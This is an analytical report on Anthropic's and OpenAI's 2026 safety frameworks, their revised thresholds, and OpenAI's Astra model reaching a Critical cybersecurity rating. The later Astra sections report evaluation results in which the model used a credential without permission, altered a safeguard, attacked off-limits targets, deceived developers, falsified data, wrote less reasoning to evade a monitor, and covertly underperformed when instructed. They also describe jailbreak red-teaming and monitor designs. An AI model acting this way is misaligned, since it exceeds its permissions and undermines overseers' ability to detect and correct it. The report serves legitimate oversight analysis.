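In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had released the model on the basis of an employee survey. He still agreed with releasing it under ASL-3 and considered every other developer's system worse. He also warned that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

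### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved many of the old policy's stronger protections to the second category, which it says it will promote but "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
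|---|---|---|
| AI research thresholds | Replacing an entry-level researcher; dramatically accelerating AI progress | Compressing two years of AI progress into one |
| Protection against theft by states | At least ASL-4 security for the higher research threshold | A recommendation to the industry |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Not included |
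| If safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent interim measures or restrict deployment and training | Delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
| Regular public reporting | Summaries of reports when deploying a model | Risk Report every three to six months |

Version 3.0 raised the research threshold considerably by dropping the lower level and keeping the old definition of the higher one, AI R&D-5. A model that could do everything a junior researcher does would no longer trigger anything by itself. Anthropic also added a category for models with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. It promises to describe these models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to be able to argue that sabotage will not make a later catastrophe substantially more likely, but does not guarantee that it can. Under version 2.2, it had to explain how it had reduced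 the risks to acceptable levels.

GovAI considered the end of the commitment to pause a central change. The old policy began with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. GovAI took this to imply that Anthropic would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also described the commitment as "implied" and called the move away from it the biggest change.

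If Anthropic could not provide ASL-3 security for a model that needed it, Version 2.2 explicitly required the company to pause training of comparable or stronger models. Anthropic had that security in place by 2026, so dropping the rule had no immediate effect.

A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. For example, Anthropic wants its own staff to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. It also wants to keep complete records of its important AI development work and have AI systems search them for signs of misconduct by employees or models. Anthropic will grade itself on these public goals and can change them. It says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it.

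### The pressure to find a model harmless

Karnofsky argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to misjudge its own models. Gallagher quotes him as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have meant a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

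The decisions on AI R&D-4 are a poor test of this argument, because crossing that threshold required little more of Anthropic. It already had the required security, and it had promised a sabotage report whether or not a model crossed the threshold, so it had little incentive left to deny a crossing. The incentive would have been much stronger at CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5. The evidence on CBRN-4 was uncertain, and Anthropic had just made one of its warning lines harder to reach. This doesn't show that commercial pressure distorted the decision, but an outsider would have had trouble detecting it if it had, because Anthropic's employees chose the lines and interpreted the results.

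The sabotage reports also suggest that a developer can keep the threshold but apply the safeguards early, so that it matters little whether the model has crossed it. This works only if the developer can implement them. Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost but might find higher levels impossible without help from governments and other companies. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

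As evidence, Anthropic cited a report in which RAND found that its highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. But the protection that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations is mostly SL4, one level below. The finding on SL5 does not show that SL4 was unachievable, although Anthropic did warn in version 2.2 that the higher research threshold might need more than ASL-4 security.

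Anthropic's other main argument was that if one developer paused to make its models safe while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Gallagher, Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that it had not yet faced this situation, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

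### The clause on rivals

The old policy already addressed this problem. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. According to GovAI, Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.

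Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total danger. If it used the clause, it had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. GovAI concludes that the clause made all of Anthropic's safeguards conditional in principle, though it was in a footnote and many readers thought the commitment to pause was binding.

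Version 3.0 reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to maintain strong safeguards unless a competitor's conduct gave it a reason to lower them. Now it starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them if its competitors' conduct gives it a reason to. It promises to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations:

- **A clear lead:** Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but the duty lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
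- **Careful competitors:** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match their overall level of protection.

A third promise, to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower, does not require any delay.

These promises do not cover the situation Anthropic describes as the problem, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. A model also counts as "highly capable" only if it has reached the new research threshold, so no model below that level can trigger either duty to delay.

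If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because competitors would create similar risks anyway, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also publish its analysis of the competition and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The procedure is stricter than it was under the old clause, which did not mention the Board or the Trust. But Anthropic no longer has to show that a competitor has passed a threshold without safeguards before relying on this reasoning.

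### Whether changing a promise breaks it

Critics saw the rewrite as proof that companies abandon voluntary commitments when they become expensive. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate safety rules that reduced their returns. Gallagher concludes, much as Kaplan does, that the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic.

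Defenders of the change reply that updating a policy is different from violating it. They say a violation would be something like publishing a misleading Risk Report, retaliating against an employee who reports a breach, or relying on competitors' conduct without the approval of the Board and the Trust. They also argue that following the old policy would have led to worse outcomes, because other developers had made few serious commitments and governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped.

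The reply is correct about the rules, since nothing in version 2.2 protected the commitment to pause from amendment. The one technical doubt is that Anthropic had promised to publish each new text before it took effect, but it announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. The new version allows same-day publication.

But the distinction does not answer the critics' main complaint. People who relied on the old policy mostly understood it as a promise not to release dangerous systems, and GovAI notes that Anthropic did not correct this impression. Few would have thought the promise worth much if it had said that Anthropic could change its mind first. A company that can amend any rule before breaking it can always comply, so compliance alone is weak evidence that the policy restrains it.

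Researchers at GovAI were critical of the change at first but became more favourable. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy its weaker promises but not its new reports. A pause could have alarmed the public and pushed governments to act, whereas a report that admits a high risk but justifies the release would probably have less effect. They also thought that Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation if only collective action could solve the problem.

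They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and in the end they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise it would not have kept. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and that no other leading developer explained its decisions in such a structured way or regularly reported on models it used only internally. This is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it means accepting that the old commitment would probably have failed when it was needed.

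### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July 2026. It changed the automated research threshold twice, in version 3.1 on 2 April and version 3.4 on 8 July. These edits matter because the threshold also determines when Anthropic may have to delay a model and when it must obtain an outside review.

Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, the doubling plausibly has a lot to do with automation, and the trend points to further acceleration. Anthropic compares the speed with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to the work.

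Suppose that growth in computing power and better algorithms used to make AI training nine times more effective each year. Doubling the speed of progress would mean fitting two years' gains into one, so training would have to become 9 × 9, or 81, times more effective each year. Now suppose that human researchers start to run out of ideas and would achieve only a threefold yearly gain alone, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as humans would achieve alone, since 9 is 3 × 3, but the threshold has not been crossed because progress is no faster than before.

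Anthropic made this choice because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and it thinks a steady trend could well stay steady. That aim is defensible, but the second test now depends on the pace of the whole field, which outsiders can't easily connect to any particular model. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the new policy, important duties therefore still depend on a finding that Anthropic makes about itself and would prefer not to make, which is the weakness Karnofsky saw in the old policy.

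In version 3.3, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the February version, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since May, the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The change can't be described as simply stricter or looser, because the threshold now requires less harm but more ability.

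Anthropic added a clarification that may reassure critics. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that the company may also pause in other situations, and it now states that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, so Anthropic could continue without breaking the policy.

### Risk Reports and their reviewers

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks, whereas an Anthropic system card mostly covers a single launch. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the danger that remains after its safeguards, say whether it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk.

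In the first report, published in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or its weaker models automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* traces this conclusion back to the survey. Anthropic argued that a model unable to do an entry-level researcher's job could not automate research more broadly. Its main evidence that its models could not do that job was the 16 employees' answers. The reasoning is sound if the survey was right, but it will no longer apply once a model can do that job, even if the model is still far from the new threshold.

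METR's review was more than the policy required. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. In February, Anthropic said none of its models yet met the condition and it was running pilot reviews. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

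Outside reviewers have limited influence because they see the report only after Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it and sent it to the Board and the Trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic can make a decision without waiting for their comments, though it hopes to have future reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report.

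Anthropic's staff are another check. In version 3.0, the company promised to show the unredacted reports to all employees with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted version, saying that some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

Later models have not changed the overall conclusion. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic states that the model is "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers and has not caused a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones, and applies ASL-3 protections.

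### Restricting Mythos without a cybersecurity threshold

Anthropic has never had a formal threshold for cyberattacks. It explained in the Opus 4.5 system card that it did not know whether a single attack could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, since none had done so. Version 2.2 instead listed cyber operations as a danger to keep under review, and Anthropic said it would consider limiting access to models with advanced hacking skills. Version 3.0 does not list cyber operations.

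Meanwhile, the models improved quickly. Given 30 attempts at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a standard hacking test. Anthropic could no longer use its existing tests to track progress. The company introduced faster detection of misuse and said it might begin to block malicious traffic in real time, although its policy required neither.

Anthropic went further with its next generation of models, releasing one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. This arrangement resembles OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, except that OpenAI introduced its programme for a model it treated as having reached a named threshold.

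The restrictions on Mythos 5 show that a developer may impose strong safeguards even when no threshold requires them. Without a threshold, though, outsiders have no standard for judging whether Anthropic acted too late, or what a later model would have to do to need the same restrictions. Anthropic has promised to keep its biological protections in place, but it could relax Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards without breaking any threshold rule in its policy.

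## August and September 2026: OpenAI's Astra reaches the Critical cybersecurity threshold

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. No OpenAI model had reached that level before. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it said it lacked definitive evidence and was being cautious, but it stated outright that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra two days after the announcement.

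### What Critical adds to High

A Critical model creates a new kind of threat instead of adding to existing ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

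A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so have had no time to repair. A hardened system has extra defences that make flaws difficult to exploit. A model that could automatically break into ordinary company networks might be rated High. To meet the first Critical condition, it would have to break into many hardened systems using zero-days. OpenAI warned that a single attacker with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

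The main duties for a Critical model also begin earlier than those for a High model. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development, even if it never plans to release the model, because someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could attack other systems during training. OpenAI also promised additional safeguards for models that it forecasts will become Critical.

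In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified a Critical standard for these safeguards. It promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified one, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI first described Astra around the beginning of August, when it announced that the model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). Within days, internal tests showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level and said so publicly the next day. SiliconANGLE noted that OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra might meet.

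OpenAI also announced stricter security for Astra and paused any internal work on it that did not yet comply. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI was already tightening security on its research systems because AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained more fully what the company had stopped, and gave the incident and the early evidence on Astra as two separate reasons for slowing down.

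OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical cybersecurity threshold. It released the model on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The release came 27 days after the first warning. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was a delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. They had only two days to respond between the formal finding and the launch, and they did not get the detailed evidence until launch day.

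### What stopped and what ended the pause

OpenAI paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time. Much of this work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Duration | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From immediately after the incident; some code execution returned "fairly quickly" | A separate check that each kind of work could resume safely |
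| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; smaller-scale work resumed first |
| Internal Astra work that did not meet the new controls | From 7 August; much of it was still on hold on 18 August | Moving the work to systems that met the controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August; no start date given | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
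| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Not stated |

OpenAI's September post attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra had played no part, so that pause was not the halt described in the framework. The doubts about Astra led directly to a narrower pause, which stopped only work that failed the new security requirements and let Astra training and testing that met them continue.

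The interruptions still appear to have set OpenAI back. It wrote that raising its security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not quantify either, and a company has reason to emphasise its sacrifices. But holding back its largest training run affected future models as well as the one it was about to sell. No earlier threshold crossing had visibly interrupted a developer's training in this way.

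### The evidence for the rating

Astra's most striking score was 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a widely used browser component into working attacks. It achieved this even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The benchmark counts a model's best results over five attempts at each flaw, so some of Astra's attempts may have failed.

OpenAI also warned that the score might be inflated, because Astra's training data could have included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but exploited a different one it had memorized. ExploitBench alone could not have established the Critical level, which depends on finding unknown flaws rather than exploiting known ones.

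OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far less text. It also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

The most direct evidence came from long tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself or other subordinate agents.

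Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the products' names.

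Other tests showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges using real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Attacks on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

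The third result matters for safety inside OpenAI because it suggests Astra could defeat some of the software that might help contain it. OpenAI said this software was only the first layer of its defences, with stronger barriers behind it.

In Irregular's tests, Astra discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's success against a hardened operating system, and the system card does not explain the difference. Irregular and OpenAI may have used "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given the model more time and computing power.

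The first Critical condition also requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system in its own long tests. The published evidence shows clearly that Astra could do what the condition describes against some important systems, but less clearly that it could do so against many. OpenAI could have used Irregular's finding to argue for a High rating. Its judgement is more credible because it chose Critical, which imposed more duties.

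### Whether OpenAI should have halted development

Axios reported in August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that its framework required this. However, the framework requires a halt for a Critical model without a specified standard, and OpenAI never announced a complete halt.

OpenAI can argue that the halt did not apply on 7 August because it had not yet found that Astra was Critical. Version 2 of the framework does not generally treat doubtful cases as crossings. Without that finding, OpenAI had to provide additional safeguards for a model it expected to become Critical, but did not have to stop all work.

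This argument no longer holds after OpenAI made the finding. The company has said only that it had done so by 1 September. On 28 August, it restarted the large run for future versions of Astra after introducing new requirements for the training environment. If those requirements and its other controls together amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI was free to continue. The framework required it to specify a standard but did not require it to publish one.

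OpenAI has described many of its new controls, but its posts and the system card do not present them as a standard for Critical models, whereas the framework's appendix lists security practices that the company "will require" for High models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI fulfilled its promise by writing down what Critical models need and then meeting that standard. It may instead have decided afterwards that its improvements were enough, which would defeat much of the promise's purpose.

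OpenAI also appears not to have updated the framework first, as it had expected to. On 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, it still described revising the framework as future work. The September post and the system card applied the existing definition without announcing an update. OpenAI had not firmly promised to update the framework first, but not doing so meant that, like Anthropic with ASL-4, it could write its rules when it already had a particular model to apply them to.

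### Protection during training and internal use

Several of the safeguards that a Critical model needs during development arrived only after Astra had become highly capable.

| Safeguard | When it was due for a Critical model | When OpenAI introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated systems for training and testing | During development | After the incident; the strictest rules covered Astra by 18 August, but some work had yet to move |
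| Monitoring whenever Astra used tools | During development | Required for all such use from 7 August |
| Encryption and tighter access to the weights | During development | Under way on 7 August |
| Alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use | During development | After the warning in August or shortly before; no exact date |
| Limits on the strongest cyber functions | Before external release | At launch |
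| Monitoring of Astra's own actions for customers | Before external release | At launch, with some gaps |

OpenAI had monitored internal models before August. It concentrated on coding agents, other internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. But it acknowledged that it had not covered every training run or internal use in which a model had tools. The pause of 7 August implies that some work on Astra was done under weaker controls than OpenAI now considered necessary.

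Under the new monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each piece of text. They pass suspected problems to slower AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning in context. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

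Capabilities develop during training, so it would be unfair to expect OpenAI to have recognised a Critical model before testing it. The company also published its warning within a day of reaching its preliminary conclusion. But its duty to protect models that it forecasts will become Critical exists because tests may come too late. OpenAI cited its June 2025 warning about biology as a precedent, but this time it warned the public only when a model might already have crossed the threshold.

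It is also unclear whether OpenAI had forecast this crossing before August. If it had, it was obliged to add safeguards from the time of the forecast. Otherwise, the framework failed to give the company enough warning. OpenAI has not published the dates or content of its internal forecasts, which would help show which explanation is correct.

OpenAI accepted that the framework required safeguards for internal use of Astra, a point that had been disputed for GPT-5.3-Codex. It cited both the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously". That wording is consistent with OpenAI's narrower reading of the framework in February, so the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex remains unresolved, although it made no practical difference to Astra.

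### Limits on what users could do

OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions more tightly than those of its earlier models. A small group of testers would receive access first, then vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The model remained available to ordinary users for many other tasks.

Of the tasks that required a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completed 2.4 percent with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Such demonstrations prove that a flaw is dangerous, and both defenders and attackers can use them. Daybreak Blue still limited what vetted users could do. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that had no defined defensive purpose.

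These limits had a commercial cost, since OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The company conceded the restrictions would block some legitimate work on repairing flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to expand access over time, so the strength of the safeguard will depend on how carefully it vets new users.

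For everyone else, OpenAI relied on the model's refusals, automated monitors and action against suspicious accounts. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber requests disguised with jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may exaggerate the improvement, because the prompts came from programs designed to defeat earlier OpenAI models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

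Four private organisations also attacked the combined safeguards, with more information about the monitors than a normal user would have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack first had to get round OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI then judged it partly on how much of the model's ability remained. OpenAI's own automated attacks did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

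### Preventing harmful actions by Astra itself

A model that can break into well-defended systems could be misused, but it could also break in without a user's permission while trying to finish a task. OpenAI said its main protection was Astra's alignment, with monitoring as a second layer.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra behaved considerably better than GPT-5.6 Sol. One test gave both models very difficult hacking tasks that they could appear to solve by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in about 55 percent of cases at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated how the models would behave on 54,218 tasks from its own employees. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

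Astra still made serious mistakes in the simulation. For example, it used a secret credential without permission and changed a safeguard so that it could install unreviewed software. In another test, Astra tried to get around a warning or restriction in 19 percent of the cases where it met one, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in simulated settings where the model appeared to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, or about 12 percent, Astra went beyond the task and attacked outside targets. It wrote malicious code for public software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions more clearly prohibited internet use, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 attempts.

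No real systems were at risk. Astra often suspected that its environment was simulated, and it might behave better if it believed the targets were real. But the institute noted that models from other developers had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions. Astra's suspicions are therefore not a reliable reason to dismiss the result.

Apollo Research also found Astra's good behaviour hard to interpret. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. At the highest reasoning effort, however, in about half of the samples Astra mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo had only three days to test the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

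Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to warn more clearly that finding no failures in its tests did not mean Astra would be reliable elsewhere. It also expanded its discussion of how the model's awareness of being tested affected the results.

### A model that can hide its reasoning

OpenAI's monitors depend partly on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), an analyst's note published the day after the launch, highlighted both this decline and the model's strong performance.

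One main reason was that Astra could solve harder problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing any reasoning, which left monitors less to read. The UK institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra had an even chance of solving mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was that Astra could control what it wrote much better. When OpenAI told the models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases of moderate length and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent.

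This ability could help a model evade detection. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack an off-limits system. When Astra did not know it was being monitored, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. Once OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, Astra wrote less and the monitor missed some attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all the attacks.

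Seeing a model's actions helps a monitor less when misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on certain tests and hide that this was deliberate. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also saw Astra's actions, caught almost none. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

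That weakness matters for the threshold system. OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical in biology, and below High in AI self-improvement, partly because its test scores fell short. If a model deliberately underperformed, such ratings could be too low. There is no evidence that Astra did so without being told to, and for some biology tests OpenAI also used versions of the model trained not to refuse. But confidence in a low score now depends more on the model's alignment, which is hard to test when the model often recognises a test.

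OpenAI replied to these concerns in the system card that most of the evidence of evasion came from experiments in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. It also found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which should limit evasion to tasks it can do without much written reasoning. These are good reasons to think that Astra may be safer than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but weaker evidence that its safeguards are sufficient for a Critical model, because that requires low risk and not just an improvement.

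OpenAI promised not to accept further declines in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not specify the limit.

The monitors on the public version also had gaps. They ran alongside the model and did not approve each action in advance, so harm could occur before they intervened. For some requests through the API, they could raise an alert but not pause the conversation.

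### Who approved the release

OpenAI said an internal Safeguards Report informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and its leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. This follows the procedure in the framework. The company published a long summary of the report but not the group's reasoning or any disagreement, and it did not say whether the Board's safety committee had reviewed the decision.

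OpenAI disclosed less about the decisions made during development. It did not say who had concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, who had made the final finding, or who had approved restarting the large run. It also did not say whether the Safety Advisory Group had judged the safeguards sufficient for training and internal use, which the framework requires for a Critical model in addition to the judgement on release.

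Outsiders can check some of the evidence. Users can test Astra's refusals and its restrictions on cyber work, and software makers can confirm the flaws that OpenAI reported to them. Irregular's results also support the finding that Astra was much more capable than the previous model. But only people with access to OpenAI's systems could confirm that the paused work stopped, that monitoring covered every use of Astra with tools, or that the weights were adequately protected. The system card again describes weight security in general terms and names no auditor.

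### Later models in the Astra family

On 22 September, OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the system card. It treated both as High in cybersecurity and biology and gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models, so not all GPT-6 models are rated Critical. A week later, OpenAI added dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra.

It is unclear how OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version. The GPT-6 Astra card, whose change log runs to 29 September, does not cover it. A stronger successor would probably also meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold, but that is an inference from GPT-6 Astra's abilities.

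## 2026: laws and outside bodies begin to check compliance

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, no law required the company to follow its own safety policy. By the time OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, California could fine a large developer for breaking its framework, and the European Commission could investigate how a developer had assessed and reduced the risks from its models. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

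### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

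The company must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks from using its models internally. But SB 53 does not set any thresholds or safeguards itself, so a company has little to comply with if it makes few commitments in its framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the bill a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

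The reporting duties are firmer. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part, by the day it releases a new frontier model. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after launch, which would break this rule today if the model were large enough for the law to cover it. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services non-public summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use.

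SB 53 barely limits how a company may change its framework, but the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before launching Opus 4, its own policy required it to publish the new text first. Under SB 53 alone, it could have waited until 13 June, three weeks after the launch.

A company that breaks its framework, misses a required report or makes a misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not failures to follow the framework. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers had responded to opponents' concerns by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have started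 in 2030.

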